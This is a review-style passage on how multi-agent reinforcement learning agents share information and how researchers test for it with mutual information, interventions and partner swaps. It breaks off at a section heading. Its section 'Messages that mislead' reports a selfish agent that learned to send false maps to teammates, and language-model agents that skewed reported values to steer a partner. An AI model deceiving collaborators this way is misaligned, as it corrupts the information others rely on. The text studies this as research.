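# How Learned Agents Inform One Another: Information Channels Behind Emergent Coordination and Methods for Exposing Them

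## Coordination, information channels and why behaviour alone does not reveal them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Agents that train together often come to coordinate their actions in ways nobody programmed, which researchers call emergent coordination. This coordination is easy to see, but quite different arrangements between the agents can produce the same behaviour, so a recording of what the agents did may not be enough to tell which arrangement produced it.

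Two cooks in a simulated kitchen can appear coordinated for several different reasons. Suppose one drops the last onion into a pot, the other arrives with a dish at about the moment the soup is ready, and they pass in a narrow corridor without bumping into each other. They may be sending each other messages, or each may be watching where the other is heading and stepping aside. They may instead have practised together until each follows a fixed route that never crosses the other's, so neither needs to look. Or they may be working separately in a kitchen with room for both, where what one does matters little to the other.

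Much of the research on coordination uses this kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built it as a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. The cooks put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both cooks a reward of 20 points. Each cook acts on a policy, which is a learned rule for choosing one of six actions based on what the cook observes (four moves, standing still, and "interact", which for instance puts an onion on the counter in front of the cook). Here the policy is a neural network. Training runs the kitchen repeatedly and adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Usually the two cooks train together, or one network plays both parts, so each policy adapts to its partner's habits.

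Between its input and its output, the network computes long lists of numbers, its hidden state. In a recurrent network, part of the hidden state carries over from one time step to the next, so it can retain information about what the agent saw earlier. This matters most under partial observation, where an agent sees only part of its environment. In the original kitchen, both cooks see everything. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) built a version in which each cook sees only the squares around it and the recipe appears on a block that may be visible to only one of them, so one cook can have information that the other needs.

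Reward is a poor guide to how a team coordinates when either agent could do the task alone. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, studied a two-player cooking game and counted how often one cook's action set up an action by the other, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. They called this a constructive interdependence if the onion ended up in a delivered soup and the cooks were not just handing it back and forth. In a layout called Counter Circuit, where either cook could do the whole job alone, they paired agents from two training methods, COLE and HSP, with copies of themselves. Both teams earned 120 points, but the COLE team averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies and the HSP team 1.82. Reward is much more informative where the layout forces the cooks to rely on each other. In teams of one agent and one human, the correlation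 between reward and interdependence was 0.81 in the forced layout and 0.19 in the optional one. Even a high count does not show how the second cook came to pick up the onion. It may have seen the onion, or it may pass that counter on every round anyway.

### Four routes

An information channel is any route by which one agent's state, goal or action affects what another agent does or represents. The simplest is a dedicated message. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (Grupen, Lee and Selman, 2021) describes this channel with two pursuers chasing an evader. Without messages, the first pursuer observes its own position, its teammate's and the evader's at time $t$, written $[q_{1,t}, q_{2,t}, q_{e,t}]$. With messages, it also observes $m_{2,t-1}$, a signal its teammate sent one step earlier, and every pursuer must choose a signal as well as a direction to move.

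Without the fourth entry, the agent still has its teammate's position. The second route, the implicit signal, is whatever an agent can learn from where a teammate is and how it moves. It requires no special equipment and no extra effort from the teammate.

Agents can also leave traces in the environment they share. In simulated kitchens that Gessler and colleagues designed so that only one cook can see the recipe, that cook often learned to put an ingredient on the middle counter, and the other learned to cook accordingly. Unlike an agent's position, a trace remains after the agent leaves, so the two cooks need not be in view of each other at the same time.

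Unlike other channels, conventions carry no information at run time. One of the kitchen layouts is a ring, where two cooks will not meet head on if both circle in the same direction. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined separately trained cooks standing in the bottom left corner of the ring with an onion in hand. Some preferred to go up, which starts a clockwise circuit, and others to go right, which starts a counterclockwise one. In a purer case, Grupen and colleagues trained three pursuers that could not see each other. Each learned to approach the evader from its own side, and they caught it from the same angles every time. The habit was rigid, and these pursuers failed once their speed dropped to 80% of the evader's.

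The agents in such a team acquired whatever they "know" about each other during training. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) suggest in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that parameter sharing, where several agents run on the same network weights, is itself a form of communication. That is a reasonable way to think about training, but at run time, sharing weights gives agents no new information about each other.

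Agents can use these routes together. An onion on the middle counter can tell a partner which recipe to make, but only because training fixed the convention that links the two. Carroll and colleagues mention a similar case from the card game Hanabi, where trained agents used the hint "red" or "yellow" to indicate that a player's newest card was playable, a convention no human partner would guess.

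Whatever the route, information that one agent sends can also be distinguished from information that another infers. This distinction is usually defined by intent. Grupen and colleagues adopt definitions in which explicit communication is deliberate, with a sender who aims to share something, and implicit communication is information inherent in behaviour that nobody deliberately communicates. Because it is far from clear what deliberation would be in a small neural network, they chose to study implicit signals, which are defined only in terms of positions and their detection. A workable test that doesn't rely on intent is whether training shaped an action for its effect on the teammate, as it did with placing the onion on the middle counter.

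Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, trained a main cooking agent with partners taken from early, middle and late stages of training. A linear classifier predicted the current partner's stage from the main agent's hidden state, with better-than-chance accuracy that grew over the episode. The partners had finished learning before the main agent started, and their networks stayed frozen, so their behaviour cannot have adapted to inform it. The main agent must have inferred their skill from what they did.

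### Swapping partners

If agents coordinate worse with strangers than with the partners they trained with, they may have learned a private convention, but the drop doesn't prove it. In Counter Circuit, cooks that Gessler and colleagues trained in the ordinary way averaged 163 points with their own partners and 59 with strangers. Playing with a stranger also leads to situations that never came up in training, such as an onion on an unusual counter, and a network can fail in these simply because they are unfamiliar.

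To separate the two explanations, they trained new cooks, each still playing only with itself, but started episodes from situations collected by pairing different cooks with one another. No two policies ever learned together, so they had no chance to agree on anything. In Counter Circuit, the average score with strangers rose from 59 to 140. In the forced layout, the gap between scores with their own partners and with strangers shrank from 61 points to 8. They concluded that cooks fail with strangers in the original kitchen mostly because the situations are unfamiliar.

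This seems too strong for the ring layout, where the new training raised the score with strangers from 96 to 198 but only narrowed the gap from 118 points to 71. The ring is also where Zhang and colleagues found cooks split between moving clockwise and counterclockwise, a disagreement that familiarity with odd situations would not settle. (Their cooks had trained on many layouts, so the comparison is loose.) In the newer kitchens with a hidden recipe, the same training hardly helps. In one of them, ordinary cooks scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with strangers, while cooks trained from varied starting situations scored 156 and −17. Swapping partners is therefore a useful test, but it needs a control, because a drop in score can mean that something in the pair's coordination was specific to the pair or that the agents were brittle.

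### Mutual information and common causes

If reward and partner swaps leave so much open, one can try to measure the link between two agents directly. The standard quantity is mutual information: how many bits knowing one variable removes, on average, from the uncertainty about another. For two variables $X$ and $Y$, such as the actions of two agents,

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

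The fraction compares how often a pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if the variables were independent. Mutual information is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

Suppose agents A and B meet again and again at a doorway that fits only one of them, and each either goes or waits. A long recording gives these frequencies:

| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
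| **A waits** | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Each agent goes half the time, so if they acted independently, every cell would be 0.25. The two large cells contribute $2 \times 0.45 \times \log_2(0.45/0.25) \approx 0.763$ and the two small ones $2 \times 0.05 \times \log_2(0.05/0.25) \approx -0.232$, for a total of about 0.53 bits of mutual information. B's action has one bit of uncertainty, like a coin toss, and seeing A's action removes a little over half of it.

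The table fits three explanations equally well. A may pick at random while B watches and does the opposite nine times in ten. The roles may be reversed, since mutual information is symmetric. Or neither agent may take any notice of the other, and both may respond to a shared signal. Suppose a light over the doorway is green half the time and red half the time. On green, A goes with probability 0.947 and B waits with probability 0.947, each independently of the other; on red they swap roles. The chance that A goes while B waits is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.947^2 + 0.053^2) \approx 0.45$, and the other cells also match the table, so the mutual information is again 0.53 bits. The light is a common cause, something that makes two agents look linked when neither informs the other.

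Conditional mutual information can tell these cases apart. It is the mutual information that remains between two variables given a third:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = \sum_z p(z) \sum_{x,y} p(x,y \mid z)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y \mid z)}{p(x \mid z)\,p(y \mid z)}.$$

When only the meetings under a green light are counted, the two agents' slips are unrelated. Every fraction equals one, so every logarithm is zero, and so is the sum. The same holds for red. If B had been watching A and the light had influenced neither agent, the full 0.53 bits would remain.

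Training can be a common cause of two agents' actions, just as the light can. Suppose a pair has learned the convention that A always goes first. The agents coordinate perfectly, but the mutual information between their actions is zero because neither action was ever uncertain. If we pool recordings of many such pairs, half of which learned "A first" and half "B first", A's action predicts B's completely. The mutual information in the pooled data is one bit, though it is still zero within each pair. Anyone who doesn't condition on the training run will therefore wrongly conclude that the agents communicate.

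Conditioning can account for a common cause only if that cause was recorded. A result of zero can also mislead. If B learns A's goal only from A's position, then A's goal and B's action share no information given that position, even though B learned the goal from it. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) build diagnostics from these two quantities in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, but warn that the quantities measure statistical dependence and do not establish cause.

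This problem occurred when Grupen and colleagues scored teams of pursuers by the mutual information between one pursuer's action and another's next action. As a baseline they included "greedy" pursuers, which run straight at the evader and ignore their teammates, so their score should have stayed flat. Instead, it rose slightly at low speeds. In the recordings, three greedy pursuers moving at 40% of the evader's speed formed a triangle around it and kept the formation for 60 time steps. The researchers called this phantom coordination. All three were reacting to the same evader, much as A and B react to the same light. This case is less clear than the light example, though, because the evader steers away from nearby pursuers, so one pursuer's approach can shift the evader and redirect the others. The pursuers may therefore really have influenced one another through the evader, even though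 none of them attended to a teammate.

### Present, used, and from the other agent

To judge what a method has established, we can ask whether the information is present in the second agent or in the signal that reaches it, whether the second agent uses it, and whether it came from the first agent or from something both agents saw or trained on.

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) sets two conditions for communication: one agent produces a signal that correlates with what it observes or intends to do, and another changes its belief or behaviour after receiving it. The first can hold without the second because, as *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out, a receiver may ignore even very informative messages. Likewise, a hidden state can encode a fact that no later part of the network uses.

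The cook that inferred its partner's skill does fairly well on all three. The classifier shows that the information is present. The evidence for its origin is strong because the experimenters chose which partner to put in the kitchen, so no common cause could have made the cook's hidden state match the partner's stage. The information must come from the partner's behaviour, though perhaps indirectly. A weak partner leaves pots half empty, and the hidden state might be tracking the pots.

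It is harder to establish whether the cook uses its estimate of its partner's skill. Zhang and colleagues compared the cook's actions in one kitchen state that occurred with partners from every stage of training. With a well-trained partner, the cook mostly dropped its onion into the nearest pot; with a weaker one, it tended to turn to another pot, where the onion would complete a soup. The visible situation was the same each time, so the difference probably came from what the cook remembered. But its memory holds more than the skill estimate, and the comparison cannot show which part changed the choice. A test would have to change only the estimate and check whether the cook turns to a different pot. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) describes an experiment of this general kind, with cooks built to base their decisions on named quantities that a researcher can overwrite.

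## Dedicated messages: telling whether anyone is listening

A dedicated message is the easiest channel to experiment on because it reaches the receiver through a separate input, which a researcher can replace without changing anything else in the scene. Early studies seldom did this. They mostly looked for patterns in what agents sent, but these patterns are a poor guide to whether any other agent responds.

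### How a channel gets its meaning

Messages on a learned channel have no meaning at first. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025) built a channel that is about as small as possible. Two agents on a 6 × 6 grid have to end up on two different goal squares. At each step, an agent's network outputs a move and a single bit, and the bit becomes an extra input to the other agent's network at the next step. The agents share a reward, which includes a penalty for landing on the same goal. If sending 1 on the way to the second goal happens to prevent such collisions, training makes the agents do it more often, and 1 comes to mean "I'm taking the second goal".

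Training can shape messages in two ways. The first treats the message as another action. The sender picks a symbol at random according to its current probabilities, and symbols that preceded a high reward become more likely. This is slow because the reward depends on much besides the message. The second connects the two networks during training, so that the receiver's errors pass back through the channel and adjust the sender directly. This only works if small changes in the sender's output make small changes in what the receiver gets, which isn't true when the sender chooses between separate symbols. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) used a standard workaround, in which the channel carried a noisy blend of symbols during training and only the most probable symbol in tests.

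Agents trained together usually end up with a private convention for using symbols, fixed in their weights. Cope and Schoots trained a teacher agent to send messages to a student, and in some training runs they reshuffled the symbols in every episode so that no fixed code could work. These pairs had to agree on a new code at the start of each episode, which made them better at communicating with agents they had not trained with.

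### Messages that nobody used

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Ryan Lowe and colleagues gave the two conditions for communication names: positive signalling for messages that depend on what the sender observes or does, and positive listening for a response by the receiver. Formally, an agent with policy $\pi$ and observation $o$ shows positive listening if some message $m$ from another agent changes its behaviour compared with a blank message $\mathbf{0}$:

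$$\lVert \pi(o,\mathbf{0}) - \pi(o,m) \rVert_\tau > 0,$$

where the bars measure the distance between the courses of events that the two inputs lead to. This is a low bar, since one effective message out of ten is enough. Cope and Schoots therefore added a sensitivity, the number of alternative messages that would have made the receiver act differently from the one it got.

*The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), a study of evolved robots, repeats the standard argument that sending signals is pointless if no one responds and responding is pointless if no one sends. By this argument, a silent population can stay silent even when communication would help everyone, and a population that sends meaningful signals must contain agents that respond to them.

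The usual measure of signalling was speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and the same agent's next action $a$, or $\mathrm{SC} = I(m;a)$. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) introduced it in a version scaled to run from 0 to 1.

Lowe and colleagues tested this measure in 2019 on one-shot games. Two agents saw a pair of payoff tables, which listed each agent's reward for every combination of actions. One agent sent a symbol, the other saw it and sent one back, and then both acted at once. The agents had 2, 4 or 8 actions each, and 4, 6 or 10 symbols. When every round used the same tables, no code emerged. The agents mostly settled on one action each, so they had nothing to announce.

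Messages began to predict actions when every round used new random tables. Speaker consistency reached 0.202, 0.510 and 0.541 nats in the three game sizes (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while random messages scored 0.016 or less. Plots of the policies seemed to show one agent clearly announcing its next move.

The researchers then trained new agents whose messages never arrived. Each agent received a random symbol in place of the one its partner had sent, so no message could influence anything. The agents "announced" their moves just as consistently as before:

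| Speaker consistency (nats) | 2 × 2 | 4 × 4 | 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working channel | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random symbols delivered | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Untrained message layer | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Rewards hardly moved either. In the 2 × 2 games agents averaged 1.43 with a working channel and 1.42 with a scrambled one.

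A single stack of hidden layers fed two linear output layers, one for actions and one for messages. For the action layer to choose well, the hidden states for games that call for action 1 must lie apart from those for games that call for action 2. A message layer that reads the same hidden states will tend to split them in a similar way, even if its weights are random, which is why an untrained message layer did about as well as a trained one. Giving messages their own network removed most of the effect, though not quite all of it in the 4 × 4 games.

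The messages were accurate but redundant, which may explain why the receivers ignored them. Both agents could see both payoff tables, and a classifier trained to predict the opponent's action did about as well without the message as with it. Lowe and colleagues suspected that the same thing could happen wherever actions and messages share layers, which is common, but they did not claim that it happens often. The agents of Jaques and colleagues also shared layers, so their speaker consistency alone is weak evidence that any agent was listening. The researchers' comparison is safer evidence, because agents rewarded for influencing others scored higher than agents with the same architecture and no such reward.

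### Measuring the receiver

An obvious fix is to replace the sender's next action with the receiver's, $a'$, which gives instantaneous coordination, $\mathrm{IC} = I(m;a')$, also from Jaques and colleagues. (Researchers also use one agent's movement in place of the message.) The probabilities come from counting how often each message-action pair occurs over many episodes, which hides any response that depends on the situation.

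Lowe and colleagues gave an example with a perfect listener. Take a random 2 × 2 payoff table and a sender that always announces its action truthfully. The receiver looks up which of its own two actions pays more against the announced one. Since the payoffs are random, its best replies to the two announcements are independent coin tosses, which gives four equally common kinds of table:

| Best reply to "1" | Best reply to "2" | Share of tables | Bits the message gives about the reply |
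|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |

In half of all tables, the receiver's action depends on the message. But across all tables, the receiver takes each action half the time, whichever message it gets. Message and action therefore look independent, and instantaneous coordination is 0 bits. If we instead compute the mutual information between message and action separately for each table, with the two messages equally likely, the average is $\tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac12 \times 1 = 0.5$ bits.

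The causal influence of communication holds the situation fixed in just this way, and it replaces counting with intervention. For a sender A and a receiver B, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Generate a new game and give each agent its observation, $o_A$ or $o_B$.
2. Read off from A's network the probability $\pi_A(m \mid o_A)$ of each possible message.
3. Feed every message to B in turn, changing nothing else, and read off B's action probabilities $\pi_B(a \mid o_B, m)$.
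4. Multiply the two to get $p(a,m)$, and add up over messages to get $p(a)$.
5. Compute the mutual information for this game, then average over $T$ games:

$$\mathrm{CIC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\text{games}}\;\sum_{a,m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

Because the researcher chooses the message, nothing that both agents saw can create a false link between the message and the receiver's action. In the random-payoff games, this measure showed almost no effect of messages on the agents' actions. The formula gives zero for a receiver that ignores messages, but the published values start from a floor of $\ln M$ for $M$ symbols, so only the excess over that floor indicates listening. The excess averaged 0.022 nats in the 2 × 2 games, 0.005 in the 4 × 4 games and 0.000 in the 8 × 8 games, so agents may still have listened a little in the smallest games.

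The formula can miss a responsive receiver because it weights each message by how likely A was to send it in that game. If A is certain to send one message, only that message counts, the logarithm is zero, and even a receiver that would obey any message scores zero. This is why the 0.5 bits above depended on equally likely messages. Weighting the messages equally is a better test of whether B *would* respond, but it risks feeding B messages it never normally gets in that situation.

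Agents with memory need more care, because an earlier event may have shaped both the message and the receiver's current state. Jaques and colleagues therefore held fixed the receiver's view $s_B$ and also its recurrent hidden state $u_B$. They measured influence as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(a_B \mid m_A, s_B, u_B)\;\big\|\;p(a_B \mid s_B, u_B)\,\big],$$

which is the gap between B's action probabilities given the message and its average probabilities over the messages A might have sent. They paid this quantity to senders as an extra reward in two games about harvesting apples. Influence turned out to be rare, exceeding an agent's own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Instantaneous coordination was high in those moments and low over whole episodes, so averaging over time can hide listening just as averaging over payoff tables does.

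### Does the listening matter?

Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024) used the brief moments of listening for a cleaner test in *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments*. Their two-player Pong has two balls, which the players must divide between them without seeing each other. At each step, the researchers swapped the incoming message for every alternative and recorded the largest change in the receiver's action probabilities. They then replaced messages with noise, either in the steps where this change was large or in those where it was small.

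With one-symbol messages, games lasted 844 steps on average with the channel intact and 803 with noise in the low-sensitivity steps. Noise in the high-sensitivity steps cut the average to 444, about the same as noise throughout (460). In a second game, where players collect targets before they expire, the corresponding averages were 231, 256, 47 and 47. The players listened only when they needed to, even though there was no penalty for sending messages. The damage from noise depended on when it came, which is strong evidence that the players used the messages. If the networks were merely breaking down on strange input, we wouldn't expect the damage to be concentrated in the high-sensitivity steps.

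The evidence from Hill and colleagues' grid world is much weaker. One agent moved up 13.5% of the time after receiving 0 and 4.5% of the time after receiving 1, which they took as a sign that messages systematically influence behaviour. But both agents saw the whole grid in that version of the task, so the sender's bit and the receiver's move could both have depended on the positions on it. The link is also slight. If the two messages were equally common, the figures for all five moves give about 0.025 bits of mutual information between message and move.

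To test whether the agents used the messages, they fixed every message at 0, and success fell from 89.4% to 88.6%. They concluded that the agents actively used the messages. But it would take roughly 12,000 test episodes in each condition for a 0.8-point drop to reach two standard errors, and even a real drop that small would mean the agents barely needed the channel. With restricted vision, which should make messages matter more, success fell from 31.9% to 30.3%.

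Switching a channel off can also make useless messages look useful. Lowe and colleagues warned that a network may fail because the input replacing the messages is unfamiliar, even if the messages contained nothing useful. They recommended training separate agents with and without a channel and comparing their rewards. If the agents with a channel earn more, the channel has some effect. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because agents without a channel may do equally well by learning a convention.

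A message can also change the receiver's action for the worse. Zuo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MUTE*, point out that a misleading message may have high mutual information with the action it spoils. They score a message by what it adds to the team's expected reward:

$$\Delta Q_i = Q(\tau, \mathbf{a}) - Q(\tau, \tilde{\mathbf{a}}).$$

Here $Q$ is a trained network's estimate of the team's future reward, $\tau$ is what the agents have observed and done so far, $\mathbf{a}$ is the team's actual set of actions, and $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}$ is what the team would do without agent $i$'s message, with $i$'s own action unchanged. Zuo and colleagues first trained teams to communicate freely, then trained them to stop sending low-value messages. This removed 80% to 90% of the communication, and the teams still performed about as well as the best alternatives. So most of what a team sends may be dispensable,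 even if receivers respond to it. But a low score does not prove that a message is empty. If two agents send the same vital fact, each message scores near zero because removing one still leaves the other.

### What the messages contain

Once it is clear that agents use a channel, researchers can test what the messages contain. Wolff and colleagues guessed at the content and trained classifiers to check. In Pong, classifiers given only the messages identified which player was higher up with 68% to 72% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Adding one player's full observation raised accuracy to between 88% and 93%. In the collecting game, classifiers used messages of up to three symbols to predict which target an agent would be moving towards five steps later, with about 78% accuracy, or 95% with the observation added. The higher figures might mean that a symbol's meaning depends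 on the scene, or that the scene alone reveals much of the answer. A classifier trained on observations without messages would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

Guessing what symbols mean only uncovers meanings the researcher thought of. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) automates the search for rules linking symbols to image properties. It studies agents playing the Lewis game, in which a speaker sees a target image and sends a message, and a listener uses the message to pick the target from a set of candidates. The algorithm groups messages by a property of the image, such as its first shape. Within each group, it finds the positions where the symbol never varies, then discards positions that are constant in every group. The remaining positions and their symbols give the rules.

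They tried it on drawings of two shapes in some spatial relation. For one set of speakers, seven of the ten positions in a message never changed. The symbols in the other three followed rules about the shapes. For instance, symbol 12 in the first of these positions went with two empty circles, and symbol 10 in all three meant that both shapes were filled but different. No rule linked any symbol to the spatial relation. The listeners picked the right image only 24% of the time and apparently never learned where the shapes were.

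On cropped photographs, the listeners were right about 95% of the time, but the code was much harder to read. Similar pictures did not get similar messages, and for one speaker the algorithm could only match a whole string of symbols to a single value, such as "skateboarding". A code can therefore work very well even if its parts have no separate meaning. The algorithm can also miss a rule because of a single exception in a group.

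All these rules describe the speaker. In the Lewis game, the message is the listener's only information about the target, so success above chance proves that the listener uses the message. But the listener may rely on different regularities from the ones the algorithm found.

Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, showed how far sending and reading can come apart. Their agents take turns as sender and receiver. The sender sees a red or a green state and the receiver, which does not, must open or close a switch. Both then get the same reward, but the sender never learns what the receiver did. Suppose that red calls for "open" and green for "close". Two agents can then settle on this arrangement:

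| | Sends on red | Sends on green | On receiving x | On receiving y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | x | y | close | open |
| **Agent B** | y | x | open | close |

Agents A and B succeed in every round, even though A sends x for red and interprets x as green when B sends it. In 1,000 runs, pairs always reached full reward. The agents interpreted the signals the same way in about 40% of the runs and in opposite ways in about another 40%.

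The misunderstanding showed up in the reward only when a third agent joined. The newcomer gets x from A on red and x from B on green, and since these agents respond to the symbol without regard to who sent it, the newcomer can't interpret x correctly for both. After 10,000 more episodes the average reward was stuck at 0.80 out of 1. Groups of three that mixed freely from the start almost always developed a shared reading and could absorb a fourth member. Groups of three in which two members never met during training developed the same misunderstanding as pairs.

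These agents kept simple tables of scores with separate entries for sending and receiving, whereas a neural network that handles both roles might link the two. The result still matters for interpretation, because a dictionary compiled from the symbols an agent sends may be wrong, or even backwards, for how the same agent responds to symbols it receives. Compiling a separate dictionary for each role avoids this problem, and the intervention in step 3 above provides the one for receiving.

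### Messages that mislead

The agents discussed so far had little reason to deceive. Blumenkamp and Prorok gave one agent a reason in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They trained a cooperative team to explore a grid, with a reward for each newly visited square and a channel for sharing lists of numbers computed from what each agent saw. They then stopped training the team and replaced one member with an agent trained only for its own reward. This agent earned 103.7 points when it could send messages and 45.5 when it could not. With the channel on, the other agents averaged 45.6 points, down from 67.1 in the original team. In two other tasks, having a channel raised the selfish agent's reward by 229% and 112%.

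To find out what the selfish agent was sending, the researchers trained a decoder on the cooperative agents' messages to reconstruct what each sender had seen. On the exploration task, the decoder scored 0.82 out of 1 for the cooperative agents and 0.29 for the selfish one, whose messages decoded into false maps of the ground it had covered.

The frozen teammates still read messages according to the old code, so that code is the right one for working out what they were led to believe, even if the reconstruction was bad only because the selfish agent had switched to a new code. Blumenkamp and Prorok also decoded the teammates' own estimates of which squares the team had covered, and found that the messages had distorted them. In a version where the selfish agent and the team did not compete for the same squares, its messages made no difference to performance. Nobody had trained the agent to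 deceive, but misleading the others earned it more reward when rewards were scarce.

The deception worked only while the rest of the team could not learn. When Blumenkamp and Prorok let the other agents resume training, those agents' average recovered to 60.8 and the selfish agent's fell to 32.9. Language models can also mislead a partner. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent that reported the values of grid squares to its partner often shifted them by a single point, which was enough to steer the partner away from the squares the reporting agent was targeting.

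## Position and movement as signals

When an agent with no message channel moves, its teammates observe its new position at the next time step, and their policies may respond. This channel is harder to experiment on than a dedicated message because moving an agent to another square also changes which squares are free and what the agent can reach, so a teammate that reacts may only be walking around an obstacle.

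*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the card game Hanabi as a test for AI, distinguishes between what an observer learns from an action's effect on the environment and what the observer learns from the fact that the player chose it. A cook who walks towards the dishes blocks part of the kitchen, and the choice to go there also suggests that a soup is nearly ready. To learn from the choice, an observer has to consider what the cook would have done in other circumstances. The choice can be an implicit signal even if the cook doesn't intend to inform anyone.

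### Three pursuers and a faster evader

The pursuit experiments of Grupen and colleagues, which Grupen later described more fully in a doctoral thesis, test how much teammates' positions can contribute to coordination. Three pursuers chase one evader in a flat world that wraps around, so an agent that leaves at one edge reappears at the opposite one. The evader therefore cannot escape permanently, and pursuers that miss it can regroup. At each step, every pursuer chooses a heading and moves at full speed. A capture earns 50 points, and each step without a capture subtracts 0.1 points.

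The evader does not learn. It always takes the heading $\theta_e$ that minimises

$$U(\theta_e) = \sum_i \frac{1}{r_i}\cos(\theta_e - \tilde\theta_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the distance to pursuer $i$ and $\tilde\theta_i$ is the direction in which that pursuer lies. The cosine is largest when the evader heads straight for a pursuer, and dividing by distance gives nearby pursuers more weight.

Suppose the three pursuers are each at distance 1 from the evader, one to its right, one above it and one to its left. The left and right terms cancel, which leaves $\sin\theta_e$, so the evader runs straight down through the middle of the widest gap. If the pursuers instead form an equilateral triangle centered on the evader, all three terms cancel and no heading is better than any other. Slow pursuers therefore need to surround the evader, and where each one should stand depends on where the other two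 are.

Slow, untrained pursuers almost never catch the evader, so they get no positive reward to learn from. Grupen and colleagues addressed this with two curricula. One started the pursuers at 1.2 times the evader's speed and lowered this to 0.4 times in steps of 0.1. The other had the pursuers gather experience in the first phase by running straight at the evader, so that each learned to chase before having to learn teamwork. Each pursuer updated its own network. Early in training, teams with only one curriculum or neither failed to learn the task.

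The researchers compared the trained team with three others:

| Team | Use of teammates' positions | Captures as the pursuers slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: runs straight at the evader | None | Drop off once the pursuers are no faster than the evader |
| Blind: same training, but cannot see teammates | None | Fail at 0.8 of the evader's speed and below |
| Pincer: hand-written encirclement | Recomputed at every step | Fail at 0.8 and below |
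| Trained, sees teammates | Learned | Still succeed at 0.5 |

The Pincer team exploits the evader's rule. Because the world wraps around, each pursuer can approach the evader by several routes, which the program represents as nine copies of the pursuer. The program checks all 729 combinations of these copies for the three pursuers and picks the one that leaves the evader with the worst escape.

The most informative comparison is between the seeing and blind teams, because they had the same curricula and learning algorithm and differed only in what they observed. Any policy that ignores teammates was also available to the blind team, yet the seeing team kept catching the evader at speeds where the blind team failed. This is good evidence that the seeing team used its teammates' positions. Seeing those positions is not enough by itself, since the Pincer program has all three and does no better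 than the blind team.

The blind pursuers may still have had some information about one another. The evader's heading depends on all three pursuers, and in Grupen's notation a pursuer's observation of the evader includes this heading. A blind pursuer could in principle use it to infer roughly where the others were pushing the evader.

If so, it made little visible use of this information. Grupen and colleagues recorded each pursuer's direction from the evader at capture in 100 successful chases per team. The blind pursuers kept to the same directions every time. The greedy and Pincer pursuers had no preferred directions. Pursuers in the seeing team each had a preferred direction but often departed from it. This team seems to have combined a loose convention about who takes which side with adjustments to where the others were. In some recordings, its pursuers moved away from the evader to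 keep the formation, which a greedy pursuer would never do.

### Phantom coordination

Grupen and colleagues also tried to measure the signals directly. They computed instantaneous coordination, using one pursuer's movement in place of the message. The seeing team's score rose as its pursuers slowed down, reaching 0.375 bits per step, while no other team scored above 0.15. The researchers concluded that the seeing team had learned to exchange implicit signals and relied on them heavily.

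The greedy pursuers ignore one another, yet their score rose a little at low speeds. This phantom coordination shows why the score need not measure bits exchanged. In the triangle that Grupen found in the recordings, one pursuer was about equally far from the evader in both directions around the wrapped world. It kept switching between left and right as one route or the other became shorter, while the other two closed in from above and below. The evader zigzagged between the three until a gap opened.

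The score averages over whole chases, so stretches like this one raise it. A greedy pursuer's heading depends only on its own position and the evader's. If we hold both positions fixed, a teammate's action doesn't help predict the heading, and the mutual information falls to zero.

It is hard to say how much of the 0.375 bits is phantom. The blind team is the best control, because its pursuers also trained together, followed a convention and reacted to a common evader, yet scored at most 0.15. But the gap between the two teams is widest at low speeds, where the blind team was no longer catching the evader and its chases must have looked quite different.

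The score can also be low when a team depends completely on its members' positions. The Pincer program uses every pursuer's position at every step, and it too scored no more than 0.15.

Grupen and colleagues also counted the steps at which the score was above its average for the chase. Those steps made up 10% to 15% of the total for most teams but nearly 30% for the seeing team at low speeds. This suggests that the links between its pursuers' actions were spread over more of the chase, but not whether the links came from the teammates or the evader. The capture results are better evidence that the pursuers used one another's positions.

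### Counterfactual influence

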